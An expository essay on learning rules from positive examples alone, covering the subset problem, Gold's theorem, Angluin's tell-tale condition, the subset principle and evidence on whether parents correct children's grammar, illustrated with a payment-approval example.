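# Learning from Positive Examples Alone: The Problem of Missing Negative Evidence

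## What a learner can and cannot tell from correct examples

Learning from positive examples means working out a rule from cases that obey it, without seeing any that break it. A child who picks up English by listening to people speak it is roughly in this position, and so is a program that must learn to recognise a disease from the files of confirmed patients. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on the task since the 1960s. The most famous result is E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that, for some collections of languages, no learner can succeed from correct sentences alone.

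If a learner's guess at the rule is too broad, every correct example agrees with it, so no number of correct examples will expose the mistake. Yet people learn where a rule stops applying. English speakers know that "Tom made me laugh" is fine and "Tom laughed me" is not, though hardly anyone has been warned against the second. How they learn this is still an open question. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) ask the same question about language models, which learn to produce text by predicting it.

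### Five approved payments

The *target* is the set of items that a learner is trying to learn, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the payments that a company permits. Theorists routinely treat a language as a set. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of the field, defines a language as any set of strings over a fixed alphabet. Under this definition, a language and a payment policy are the same sort of object, so one argument covers both.

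Take the payments first. A company sorts its payments into 200 kinds, by amount, recipient and purpose. An assistant has watched a manager approve five of them, each of a different kind, all under 50 euros and all to existing suppliers. Nobody has explained the policy. The assistant considers three possibilities:

- Rule A allows payments under 50 euros to existing suppliers (20 kinds).
- Rule B allows payments under 50 euros to anyone (60 kinds).
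- Rule C allows any payment (200 kinds).

These three candidates make up the *hypothesis class*, the collection of sets from which the learner assumes the target comes. Each approved payment is a *positive example*, an item that the learner receives as a member of the target. A refusal would be *negative evidence*, which Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, defines for languages as information about which possible sentences do not belong to the language. So far the assistant has none, and all three rules fit the five approvals. Here is what one more piece of information would do:

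| New information | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 35 euros to an existing supplier | survives | survives | survives |
| Approved: 35 euros to a new recipient | eliminated | survives | survives |
| Approved: 400 euros to a new recipient | eliminated | eliminated | survives |
| Refused: 400 euros to a new recipient | survives | survives | eliminated |
| Refused: 35 euros to a new recipient | survives | eliminated | eliminated |

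No approval can show that rule C is wrong. If A is the company's real policy, the manager can go on approving payments for years, and B and C will still fit every approval. A single refusal of a 400-euro payment would rule out C. A refusal of a small payment to a new recipient would rule out B as well.

Call the target T and the guess G. Every positive example comes from T, so it can contradict G only if it lies outside G. If G is too narrow, some items in T lie outside it, and the learner will correct itself as soon as one appears. If G contains all of T and something more, no positive example can contradict it. Only items in G but outside T could reveal the mistake (180 kinds of payment, if the guess is C and the target is A), and a stream of approvals never includes them. This is the *subset problem*. The error that goes uncorrected is *overgeneralization*, which means accepting or producing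 items outside the target.

A guess is safe from refutation only if it includes everything in the target. Suppose the assistant guesses that the company will pay existing suppliers any amount, while the real policy is B. The guess is too generous about amounts but too strict about recipients, so the first small payment to a new recipient refutes it. The difficulty of learning from examples therefore depends on how the candidates relate to one another. Johnson makes this point against writers who thought that the intricacy of a language makes it hard to learn from examples. If no two languages in an infinite collection share a sentence, the first sentence is enough to identify the language, however complicated the languages are.

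Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* works through a case with both positive and negative examples. The learner must find out on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six attributes describe each day (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water, forecast), and a hypothesis either requires a particular value for an attribute or leaves it open, which makes 973 distinct hypotheses. Mitchell tracks the narrowest and the broadest hypotheses that still fit the data. The first two examples are sunny, warm days that Aldo enjoyed. They widen the narrowest hypothesis but don't change the broadest, which is "every day". The third is a rainy, cold day that he did not enjoy. It rules out "every day" and leaves three narrower hypotheses as the broadest. After one more day that he enjoyed, six hypotheses remain. Without the rainy day there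 would be eight, including "every day".

### Starting narrow

A learner can avoid the trap by starting with the narrowest rule that fits and widening it only when an example requires it. The assistant starts with A, moves to B on seeing a small payment to a new recipient, and then to C on seeing a large one. Mitchell describes such a procedure, FIND-S, which can ignore negative examples. If the target is in the hypothesis class and the examples contain no errors, the narrowest fitting hypothesis always lies inside the target, so no negative example could contradict it.

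With three nested rules, the method leads the assistant to the real one, whichever it is, provided that the approvals eventually include every kind of payment the policy permits. Theorists usually assume this. The survey by Lange and colleagues uses "text" for an endless sequence of examples in which every member of the target eventually appears. So the subset problem does not by itself make learning impossible, and Johnson is right to complain that people confuse it with Gold's theorem. The subset problem describes a mistake that a learner could make, while Gold's theorem shows that every possible learner, however careful, fails on certain infinite collections of languages.

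Starting with the narrowest rule has its own difficulties, though, even with a finite number of cases. The assistant had only three candidate policies, but if any set of the 200 payment kinds could be the policy, there are 2^200 candidates, and five approvals leave 2^195 of them. The narrowest allows only the five kinds already seen. Exactly half of the remaining candidates allow any given unseen kind, so the examples give no evidence about whether that kind is allowed, and an assistant that considers every candidate has only memorised five payments.

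Infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of sentences, just as many curves pass through the same points, so every learner brings some restriction on the grammars it considers. Pinker (2004), in *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition*, treats this as a point of logic that gives nativists and empiricists nothing to dispute. They can still disagree about which restrictions a child has and where those restrictions come from.

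Errors are also harder to detect when a learner sees only approvals. Suppose the policy is A and the manager approves a 400-euro payment to a stranger by mistake. The cautious assistant adopts rule C, and no later approval can make it return to a narrower rule. A learner that also received refusals would eventually find that no rule fitted all the data, which Mitchell describes as a sign of faulty examples. With approvals alone, this sign never appears because C fits everything. Children also hear ungrammatical sentences. *Another look at indirect negative evidence* (Clark and Lappin, 2009) lists slips of the tongue, songs, poetry, foreigners and other children among the sources.

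### The child and the verb "donate"

English has two patterns for verbs of giving. In the prepositional dative, the recipient follows "to", as in "give a book to the library". In the double object dative, the recipient comes straight after the verb, as in "give the library a book". Many verbs allow both patterns, but for most speakers "donate" allows only the prepositional dative. They say "donate a book to the library" and reject "donate the library a book", although they understand it.

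A child who has heard "give" in both patterns and "donate" in one might conclude that each verb takes only the patterns it has appeared in, or that verbs of giving take both. Every sentence about donating that the child later hears from adults will fit the broader conclusion as well as the narrower one, just as every small payment to an existing supplier fits rule C. Researchers call this puzzle Baker's paradox, after the linguist who posed it in 1979. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, ask how a child could know that an unheard pattern is "ungrammatical, rather than simply not yet heard". Their example is "confess", which does not take the double object pattern even though its near-synonym "tell" does, so a child who reasoned from meaning alone could easily go wrong.

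Children sometimes adopt rules that are too broad, so they do not solve the problem by always keeping to narrow ones. Pinker cites "Don't giggle me" and "Button me the rest", which children are unlikely to have copied from adults. Most children who adopt such rules abandon them by adulthood. This is harder to explain than never adopting them, because the sentences children hear in the meantime do not contradict the rules.

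Learners should not be cautious about every generalization, because they would then only repeat sentences they had heard, which is not knowing a language. Speakers who had just learned the verb "fax" could say "fax him the instructions", and other speakers accepted it. A child who learns the invented word "wug" as a verb will readily say "wugged". Pinker describes the problem as children generalizing along some dimensions and not others. They freely put a new noun into a familiar sentence. The difficulty is explaining why they eventually stop using "donate" in the same pattern as "fax him the instructions".

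### What can replace the missing negatives?

The simplest replacement would be a few actual negative examples. An assistant who could ask the manager questions would need at most two: whether a 35-euro payment to a new recipient is acceptable and, if so, whether a 400-euro one is. The answers would identify which of the three rules is correct. *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) surveys learners that receive all the positive examples and some negative data, such as a counterexample when their current guess contains something outside the target. Researchers have long disputed how much correction children get and whether they could use it.

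Often nobody can supply negative examples, or nobody has collected them. Hospitals record confirmed cases of an illness but may have no list of people known to be free of it. A click on a search result is a sign of interest, but the lack of a click could have many explanations. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give both examples in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. They also recall a remark by Leslie Valiant, who founded their branch of learning theory, that one can reasonably talk about how the attributes of elephants are distributed but may prefer not to attempt the same for non-elephants.

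A learner given only correct examples can still notice that an expected item never appears and take this as a sign that the item does not belong to the target. Such an absence is called *indirect negative evidence*. Clark and Lappin give the example of a child who has heard thousands of sentences like "I am tired" and "He is tired" but never "He am tired". It seems reasonable for the child to conclude that "He am tired" is wrong. Noam Chomsky suggested in 1981 that a learner could learn this way without any corrections.

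That definition depends on the word "expected." Suppose the assistant has now seen 500 approved payments, none of them to a new recipient. The policy may forbid such payments, or perhaps no new recipient sent a bill that year, in which case their absence is not evidence of a ban. To tell these apart, the assistant needs some idea of which payments would have come up if the policy had allowed them, and the approvals do not contain that information. Clark and Lappin explain that Gold's model rules out the inference altogether, because it requires the learner to succeed even when whoever supplies the examples deliberately holds some back. They find this requirement unrealistically harsh, and it is unrealistic for a child among talking adults, but a theorist who drops it must say what the child may assume about the speech it hears.

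### What should a learner do about cases it has never seen?

The assistant can make some decisions safely even if it never discovers which rule is right. All three rules allow the 20 kinds of payment that rule A allows, so the assistant can be as certain that the 15 kinds it has not yet seen are allowed as it is about the five it has seen. The items that belong to every hypothesis consistent with the examples are called the *closure* of those examples. If the target is in the hypothesis class, it contains the entire closure.

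Approvals can make the assistant sure that some payments are allowed, but not that any payment is forbidden, because they never eliminate rule C. Ben-David and colleagues build this imbalance into their definition of the learning task. The learner sees only items from inside the target, but they score its final guess on items from both inside and outside. A wrong "yes" therefore counts against the learner even though no example could have shown that it was wrong.

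That leaves 180 kinds of payment on which the rules disagree. An assistant that refuses them all will never make a forbidden payment, but if the policy is C, it turns down nine tenths of the kinds that the company permits. If it allows them all and the policy is A, nine tenths of the kinds it allows are forbidden. The examples alone cannot settle Mitchell's question of why a learner should prefer the most specific hypothesis to the most general one, or to something in between. The assistant's choice depends partly on how much damage a wrong payment does compared with a late one, which it could not learn from seeing the manager approve another thousand small invoices.

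## Gold's theorem and Angluin's condition, 1967 to 1985

An assistant choosing among three nested payment policies can always reach the right one by starting with the narrowest. Gold's 1967 theorem is about infinite collections of languages on which every strategy fails, including this one. Gold was partly motivated by how children learn to speak, but Lange and colleagues describe his focus as theoretical. He wanted a precise model of the ability to speak a language so that he could investigate how a machine might acquire it.

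### Texts, informants and the limit

In Gold's model, a learner receives an endless sequence of strings and guesses the target language after each one. The sequence may be a *text*, which contains only sentences of the language and eventually includes every one of them, in any order and with any repetitions. Or it may come from an *informant*, which supplies every possible string and labels each one as inside or outside the language.

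The learner achieves *identification in the limit* if, after finitely many changes of hypothesis, it settles permanently on a correct description of the target. Pinker (1979) points out in *Formal models of language learning* that the learner can never know it has done so, because the next string might always force another change.

This standard is severe, since the learner must get the language exactly right on every text, even a misleading one. But it is lenient in allowing the learner unlimited time and computing power, which no child has, as Clark and Lappin (2010) point out in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*.

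A learner that always guesses Dutch, whatever it hears, learns Dutch by this definition. Learnability is therefore defined as a property of a class of languages. A class is learnable from text if a single learner identifies every language in it from every text for that language.

### How to defeat any learner

Sets of numbers can stand in for languages. Let the class contain {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on without end, together with N, the set of all positive integers. For any learner, the following procedure produces a text on which the learner fails.

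1. Show the learner the number 1, over and over. This is a legitimate text for {1}. If the learner never guesses {1}, it has failed on {1} and the proof is finished.
2. If it does guess {1}, show it a 2, and from then on alternate 1 and 2. The whole sequence, including the early run of 1s, is a text for {1, 2}. If the learner never guesses {1, 2}, it has failed on that set.
3. If it does guess {1, 2}, bring in 3 and cycle through 1, 2 and 3 until it guesses {1, 2, 3}. Then bring in 4, and carry on in the same way.

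If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it sees an endless text for {1, ..., n} but never guesses that set. If it never gets stuck, every positive integer eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for N. But the learner guesses {1}, then {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3}, and so on, changing its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on N. In either case, the class contains a language that this learner fails to identify.

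Johnson explains that describing the procedure as someone watching the learner and timing the next number accordingly is only a manner of speaking. A learner in Gold's model is a function from finite sequences to guesses, so its reply to every possible sequence is fixed in advance, and the sequence that defeats it exists whether or not anybody is watching.

*Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz, 2004) helps explain the result with two imaginary learners. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits. On the number sets, she always guesses the numbers up to the largest she has seen, so she learns every finite set but never N. Bold Bonnie is willing to guess an infinite language. If she switches to N once she has seen 1,000 different numbers, she will learn N, but she will also guess N when the target is {1, ..., 1000}, and no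 later example can correct her.

A cleverer learner might use indirect negative evidence by guessing N but switching to the smallest fitting set whenever 1,000 examples in a row bring nothing new. It gets every finite set right, because a text for a finite set eventually runs out of new numbers. It also gets N right from the text 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on. It fails on a text that repeats each number 2,000 times before moving to the next, because it abandons N again and again. Although only contrived texts like this one make the learner fail, Gold's definition requires it to succeed on every text.

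### From numbers to grammars

Gold stated the theorem for any class that contains all finite languages (those with finitely many sentences) and at least one infinite language. The same proof works with finite languages from the class in place of the number sets. If the sentences of the infinite language are s1, s2, s3 and so on, these finite languages are {s1}, {s1, s2}, {s1, s2, s3} and so on.

Linguists use the Chomsky hierarchy to classify grammars by the form of their rules. Regular languages have the most restricted rules, followed by context-free and context-sensitive languages. Buttery notes in *Formal Models of Language* (2018) that the theorem applies to all of these classes, because each contains every finite language and some infinite ones. The table gives the results that Pinker and Johnson report, with each class containing the ones above it.

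| Class | Learnable from a text | Learnable from an informant |
|---|---|---|
| Finite languages | yes | yes |
| Regular (finite-state) languages | no | yes |
| Context-free languages | no | yes |
| Context-sensitive languages | no | yes |
| Primitive recursive languages | no | yes |
| Recursive languages | no | no |

Recursive languages are those for which some program can decide whether any given string is a sentence. Primitive recursive languages are a very large part of these, and a program can list all their grammars. Pinker places human languages among the context-sensitive ones. An informant would be enough to learn any language in that class, but a text would not be enough to learn them all. Finite languages are easy to confuse with finite-state languages, and Scholz finds this mistake in MacWhinney's *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (2004).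 The paper states that finite-state grammars can be learned from positive evidence, but Gold's positive result covers only finite languages.

With an informant, the learner can find a right grammar by listing all the candidates and always guessing the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one disagrees with the target about at least one string, which the informant eventually labels, so the learner makes only a finite number of wrong guesses. With a text, the same method gets stuck on the first candidate it reaches that is too broad because, as Gold pointed out, the sample never contradicts that guess.

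Even with an informant, learnability in this sense is a very weak guarantee. By Pinker's count, a learner that tests grammars one by one from a list must go through more than 10^100 candidates to cover the finite-state grammars with only seven words and seven auxiliary symbols. Gold also proved that any general procedure that reaches some language sooner than this method does will reach another language later.

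### Gold's three ways out

Children do learn languages, so something in the model must not apply to them. Gold offered three suggestions.

One possibility was that the class of possible human languages is much narrower than the classes in the table. To be learnable from positive examples, a class that includes any infinite language must leave out some finite ones. This is easy to accept, since nobody thinks that an arbitrary list of eleven sentences is a possible human language. Specifying the narrower class is harder. Clark and Lappin point to the substitutable languages, a class that Clark and Eyraud defined in 2007. The class is infinite and includes languages with relative clauses and yes/no questions, and a simple algorithm can identify every language in it from positive examples in a reasonable time.

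Gold also suggested that children might receive negative evidence in some form that researchers had not noticed. This would make the child's situation more like learning from an informant, though perhaps not much more. Scholz stresses that the informant theorem assumes a learner who eventually receives all the facts about what is not in the language, and occasional corrections provide far less than that.

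His remaining suggestion was that the order of the examples might carry information, and he proved that it can. Suppose that a fixed rule determines which sentence comes at each moment, and that the rule is a primitive recursive function. A program can list all such functions, so the learner can try to identify the rule instead of the language. It goes down the list and keeps the first rule whose predictions have all been correct so far. Any rule that produces a different sequence must eventually predict a wrong sentence, which eliminates it, much as a labelled non-sentence eliminates a grammar that generates it. From texts like these, a learner can identify every language that any grammar can generate, which is more than it can identify with an informant. The learner ends up with a program for producing the sentences, which may not help it recognise whether a given string is one of them.

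Pinker remarks that it is hard to believe that the time since a child began learning determines every sentence the child hears. He also describes a milder assumption, which the computer scientist Jerome Feldman proposed in 1972. It supposes that the learner knows a date by which every sentence of, say, five words or fewer will have appeared, and so can treat any such string still missing on that date as a non-sentence. Adults speak to children in longer sentences as the children grow, but they never stop using short ones, so a child would have no obvious way of knowing when the date had come.

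Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published their study of how parents respond to children's sentences in 1970, three years after Gold's paper, so Gold could not have used it, as some later accounts claim. MacWhinney, for example, writes that Gold relied on its results when he argued that children do not receive negative evidence. Pinker's 1979 review does connect the study to Gold's work, citing it to argue that children learn from something like a text. Gold himself had suggested that children might be corrected in ways that go unnoticed, as one possible explanation of how they learn language despite his theorem.

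Other researchers have changed the definition of success. In a 1974 result that Pinker reviews, Wharton showed that a learner can succeed from a text on any primitive recursive language if it only has to come within a chosen distance of the target. Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, proved a condition that any class of languages must meet for a learner to get ever closer to the target instead, whatever the measure of distance. Gold's theorem follows as a special case.

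One can also give the learner more information about each example. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues from the same year, in which each example comes with a record of the steps a machine takes to accept it. These records make classes throughout the Chomsky hierarchy identifiable. Another line of work, begun in 1969, treats the examples as random draws.

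### What people get wrong about the theorem

Johnson collected misreadings of Gold from across cognitive science, several of them natural mistakes. Terrence Deacon wrote in 1997 that Gold had shown that languages as structurally complex as human ones cannot be learned without correction. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense. Any single language is learnable in that sense, because a learner that always guesses it will be right. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages relate to one another, as in the subset problem, and it arises in the proof above even though every set there is trivially simple.

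Gold's impossibility proof begins with an arbitrary learner, so it covers learners that prefer simple rules, forget most of what they hear or consider only a few grammars at a time. Some critics have mistakenly supposed that Gold was describing one naive learner, and that children escape the theorem by being cleverer or more biased. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff objected that "Gold's learner was an unbiased learner", and Fiona Cowie objected that children do not test every logically possible grammar. Johnson suspects that the critics were thinking of the learner that works down a list. Gold used that learner to show that certain classes *are* learnable, but did not use it in the impossibility proof.

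Gold's proof can also apply to learners who, like children, hear sentences in context rather than as bare strings. A "sentence" in the model can be any item, so it may include a description of the speaker's tone, the meaning and the situation. The proof still holds if the class of these enriched languages contains an endless chain and its union.

Jesse Prinz proposed in 2002 that children get indirect negative evidence by predicting what adults will say and noticing when a prediction fails. Johnson replies that this could help with the subset problem but cannot overcome Gold's theorem. However long the learner is prepared to wait for the expected items, some text will delay them longer, as happened to the learner with the 1,000-example rule.

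The most consequential misreading of Gold's theorem uses it to argue for innate grammar. The argument is roughly that children learn language from only a text, which would be impossible without limits on the languages they can consider. Since children need these limits from the start, the argument concludes, the limits must be inborn. Robert Matthews wrote in 1989 that Gold's result and one further fact "effectively dispose of" the empiricist hope of discovering any grammar from a text.

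The theorem does not specify where a learner's limits come from. They might come from a special faculty for language, or from memory and processing in general. Clark and Lappin add that a learner need not contain a description of the languages it can learn. For example, a learner that only memorises sentences will identify every finite language and no infinite one, without having been told that languages are finite.

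Johnson's main objection is to the word "learnable". When people say that children can learn human languages, they mean that nearly any normal child, in nearly any normal setting, will acquire something close to the local language by about the age of five. Gold meant that a learner gets the language exactly right, on every text, after some finite time, however long. Neither implies the other. Johnson quotes an estimate that a child hears about 4.3 million sentences before acquiring a language. If Gold's model imposed that number as a deadline, no learner could succeed on even two different languages that share a sentence. A text could repeat the shared sentence 4.3 million times, then continue with sentences from whichever language the learner had not guessed. Nobody would conclude from this that a child could not learn either of two languages with a sentence in common.

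Johnson concludes that little of psychological interest follows from the theorem, and compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which doesn't prevent people from building calculators. This seems right about innateness but slightly too dismissive overall. Gold's assumptions together contradict the fact that children learn to talk, so anyone explaining how they do it has to reject at least one, and it is useful to know which. Scholz points out against MacWhinney that a theory that only makes the child more cautious leaves all of the assumptions in place, and the example of Cautious Connie shows how such a theory fails.

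### Angluin's tell-tales

Gold had shown that some classes of languages are identifiable from text and others are not. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin gave a condition that separates the two. A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite set T of sentences of L such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. If the learner may be any function, computable or not, a class is identifiable from text exactly when every language in it has a tell-tale.

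The intervals of whole numbers, such as {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, form a learnable class, even though there are infinitely many of them and many lie inside others. The endpoints 3 and 7 are a tell-tale for this interval, because any interval that contains both also contains everything between them. A learner can guess the interval from the smallest number seen to the largest. If it sees 5, then 3, then 7, it guesses {5}, then {3, 4, 5}, then {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. The last guess correctly includes 4 and 6, which the learner never saw.

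In Gold's class, {1, 2, 3} has the tell-tale {3}, since every set in the class that contains 3 also contains 1 and 2. But N has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of numbers has a largest member, m, and the set {1, ..., m} contains the collection but is a proper subset of N. The class becomes learnable if we remove N.

Two classes can each be learnable even though their union is not. Jain and Sharma's *On the Intrinsic Complexity of Language Identification* discusses sets that contain every positive integer from some starting point upwards, such as {3, 4, 5, ...}. The starting point alone is a tell-tale, so the learner only has to guess the set that starts at the smallest number it has seen. If that number is 8, the learner will change its guess at most seven more times. These endless sets are therefore learnable, as are the intervals, but the two classes combined are not, because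 they include Gold's class. The sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on are intervals, and N is the endless set that starts at 1.

Tell-tales are enough because the learner can go through a list of the languages and guess the first one that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The target's own tell-tale will eventually appear. If a wrong language earlier in the list lacks some sentence of the target, that sentence will turn up and rule it out. If the wrong language strictly contains the target, part of its tell-tale must lie outside the target, because a language's tell-tale never fits inside a strictly smaller language in the list. That part never appears in the text, so the learner never guesses this language. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the learner eventually settles on it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), which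 is mainly about learners that need only produce new valid sentences, describes Angluin's condition as what makes it possible to avoid overgeneralizing without negative examples.

A theorem that Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975 implies that tell-tales are also necessary. If a learner identifies L, some finite sequence of L's sentences must exist after which no further sentence of L would change its guess. Otherwise one could keep inserting sentences that change the guess, and so build a text for L on which the learner never settles. The sentences in that finite sequence form a tell-tale. If a smaller language in the class contained them all, a text for it could begin with the same sequence, and the learner would keep guessing L forever.

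A learner that is a computer program must have some way of finding the tell-tales, because their existence alone is not enough. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that Angluin had already shown this to be an extra requirement.

Angluin's main example was the class of pattern languages. A pattern mixes fixed letters with variables, as in "a x b x", and its language contains every string that results from replacing each variable with a non-empty string, the same one each time the variable occurs. Angluin proved that these languages are learnable from positive examples. A pattern can't be longer than the strings it produces, so a single example leaves only finitely many patterns to consider. This argument fails if variables can also be replaced with the empty string. Lange and colleagues report that it was unknown for many years whether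 this larger class was learnable, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not for several alphabet sizes.

*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) extends identification in the limit to learners that give a short list of guesses and succeed if the target is on it, and generalises the tell-tale condition to these learners. For Gold's class, it is enough to guess both N and the set of numbers up to the largest seen so far. One of these guesses will eventually be right and stay right, but the learner will never find out which.

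### Guess the smallest language that fits

In 1985 the computational linguist Robert Berwick formulated the *subset principle* to keep learners from overgeneralizing. A learner following it chooses a language that fits the examples and contains no smaller language that also fits them. The principle applies the strategy of starting narrow to languages in general.

For intervals, the principle produces the successful learner described above. For Gold's class, it produces Cautious Connie. A learner that follows the principle never guesses N, even when N is the target, because some finite set inside N always fits the examples seen so far. The principle keeps a learner from guessing too broadly, but it guarantees success only for classes in which the smallest language that fits the examples is eventually the target. Children do not follow it strictly, since they overgeneralize and say things like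 "Don't giggle me".

Applying the principle can also be difficult. The learner has to know which languages lie inside which, and for context-free grammars no algorithm can decide this in every case. It also has to know which examples its guess must fit, and Pinker thinks it unreasonable to suppose that children remember every sentence they have heard. Forgetting examples does no harm with intervals, because the current guess already records the smallest and largest numbers seen, but it can do harm with other classes.

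Suppose the assistant from the payments example knows that its company permits at least two of three kinds of payment (rent, travel and software). It sees the manager approve a rent payment and, since a second kind must be allowed, guesses rent and travel. Then the manager approves a software payment. An assistant that remembers the rent payment changes its guess to rent and software, and if the manager later approves a travel payment, to all three.

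An assistant that remembers only its current guess cannot tell whether it ever saw a travel payment or merely assumed that travel was allowed. If it keeps both rent and travel and adds software, it will allow all three, and no approval will ever correct it if the real policy is only rent and software. To obey the subset principle, it must drop rent or travel when it adds software. But if the company permits all three, each approval outside its current pair will make it switch to another pair. It will keep switching indefinitely, always forbidding some kind of payment that it has already seen the manager approve.

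## Are children corrected? The evidence from 1970 to 2003

Psychologists searched recordings of parents talking with small children for Gold's unnoticed negative evidence, and for decades they disagreed about what they had found. The dispute involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether parents respond differently to ungrammatical sentences, whether children learn anything from the difference, and whether they need it to learn the language.

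### What parents approve of

Brown and Hanlon's 1970 study used recordings of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. They compared the parents' replies to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found no difference in how often the parents expressed approval or disapproval. The parents cared whether the child had said something true, so "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" got the reply "That's right."

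Brown and Hanlon also tested whether bad grammar made children harder to understand, which would give children a reason to improve it. The parents were no more likely to misunderstand ill-formed questions and negatives than well-formed ones. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, objected that Brown and Hanlon had counted only explicit approval and disapproval, had tested for misunderstanding only with questions and negatives, and had ignored everything a parent said after the first reply.

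Later studies agreed with Brown and Hanlon about explicit approval. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, repeated the analysis with 40 mothers and their children, ten pairs for each age from two to five, and got the same result. Demetras and colleagues recorded four mothers with their two-year-olds. About 15% of the mothers' first replies expressed approval and 3% corrected the child, and the corrections were at least as frequent after well-formed speech as after ill-formed speech. When a boy called Alex said "orange juice", his mother answered "No" and then "That one's not orange". Every explicit response in the recordings concerned meaning or truth, except one in which a mother approved of her child saying "please".

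Parents occasionally correct grammar outright, but children may ignore them. MacWhinney repeats an exchange that David McNeill published in 1966, in which a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother tells the child to say "Nobody likes me". After they repeat this eight times, the mother asks the child to listen carefully, and the child says "Nobody don't likes me", adding the "s" but keeping the double negative.

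### Repetitions, recasts and questions

Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues also found a difference that Brown and Hanlon's categories had missed. Mothers of two-year-olds were more likely to repeat a sentence if it was ungrammatical, counting both exact repetitions and versions that expanded or corrected what the child had said. They repeated 21% of the ungrammatical sentences, according to *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995). The difference disappeared with older children.

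A *recast* is a reply that keeps the child's meaning but changes the form, as when a child says "See ball" and a parent answers "See the ball". Morgan and colleagues report that a 1988 study by John Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz found recasts after 15% of ill-formed utterances. Demetras and colleagues also looked at questions, and found that about a quarter of the mothers' first replies asked the child to clarify something. Three of the four mothers responded to ill-formed utterances most often with such a question, but all four usually continued the conversation after well-formed ones.

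By 1989 five studies had found some difference in how parents respond to children's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so parents do provide some information about grammar. Bohannon and Stanowicz thought this could make many of the proposed innate constraints on language unnecessary.

The replies are hard to interpret, though. When a boy called Ben said "hat", his mother asked "She has a hat on?" She might have missed the point of the remark, been unsure what he meant by the word, or not known what part it played in the sentence. Six judges already knew English, which the child was still learning, but they could not reliably say what kind of error had prompted the mothers' replies unless the child had mispronounced something.

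Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, suspected that the pattern might come from how researchers sort the replies. Almost everything parents say is grammatical, so their exact repetitions will mostly follow grammatical sentences even if the parents ignore grammar. Recasts raise a similar difficulty, because a parent can supply a missing article only when the child has left one out. A psychologist with a transcript can see which replies corrected an error and which merely changed the wording, but a child would already need to know the grammar to tell them apart. The objection is weaker for clarification questions, since a parent can ask one after any sentence.

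### Eighty-five repetitions

Marcus's best-known objection is that a child can learn very little from a single reply, because parents sometimes repeat good sentences and often let bad ones pass. He concluded that a child would have to say exactly the same sentence at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

A simplified calculation with assumed rates shows how the number can get so large. Suppose that a parent repeats 21% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones, and that the child starts out thinking a sentence is as likely to be wrong as right. Each time the parent repeats the sentence, the odds that it is wrong go up by a factor of 21/12, or 1.75. Each time the parent replies in some other way, they go down by a factor of 79/88, or about 0.9. One repetition therefore raises the probability of an error from 50% to 64%, and about five replies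 of other kinds cancel it out. If the sentence really is wrong, the average gain in the logarithm of the odds each time the child says it is

0.21 × ln(21/12) + 0.79 × ln(79/88) ≈ 0.0323.

To be 95% certain, the child needs odds of 19 to 1, which means a total gain of ln 19, or about 2.94. At a gain of 0.0323 per utterance, that takes about 91 utterances of the same sentence.

Marcus's calculation assumes that the child remembers every sentence and the replies to it, knows which replies are more common after errors, and judges each sentence separately. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In the transcripts that Morgan and colleagues studied, Adam left out an article before a noun 2,077 times. If he had treated all these sentences as tests of a single rule, he would have reached Marcus's number, 91 replies, very quickly. But he would first have had to suspect that the articles were the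 problem, when the verbs, subjects or word order might also have been wrong. The number is therefore a good objection to the idea that children learn from replies if they keep a record of individual sentences, but a weaker one if they have already narrowed the problem to a few possible rules.

He also argued that no kind of feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. The other studies support this. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found their difference only at age two, and Ben's mother never explicitly corrected him in the sample. Adam, Eve and Sarah heard recasts after 35% to 41% of their missing articles, far above the 15% that Bohannon and Stanowicz found for errors in general, so parents must recast some other errors quite rarely. If children nevertheless overcome all these errors, no single kind of feedback can be essential. This seems a better argument than the one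 about 85 repetitions, because it doesn't depend on exact rates. It is still possible, however, that every child needs some feedback and that different children rely on different kinds.

### What children do with the replies

A child who took every recast as a correction would sometimes be misled. Morgan and colleagues imagine a child who says "He turned the light on" and hears "Yes, he turned on the light". The child's sentence was grammatical, but the parent rearranged it just as a parent might rearrange the ungrammatical "What that can do?" into "What can that do?"

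To test whether recasts help, researchers went back to Adam, Eve and Sarah and collected more than 9,000 uses of nouns such as "dog", which in English need an article or a substitute for one. The children at first overgeneralized by treating the article as optional. If recasts work as corrections, a child who has just heard one should be more likely to include the next article. Adam included it 23% of the time after a recast and 34% of the time after a neutral reply. For Eve the figures were 29% and 37%.

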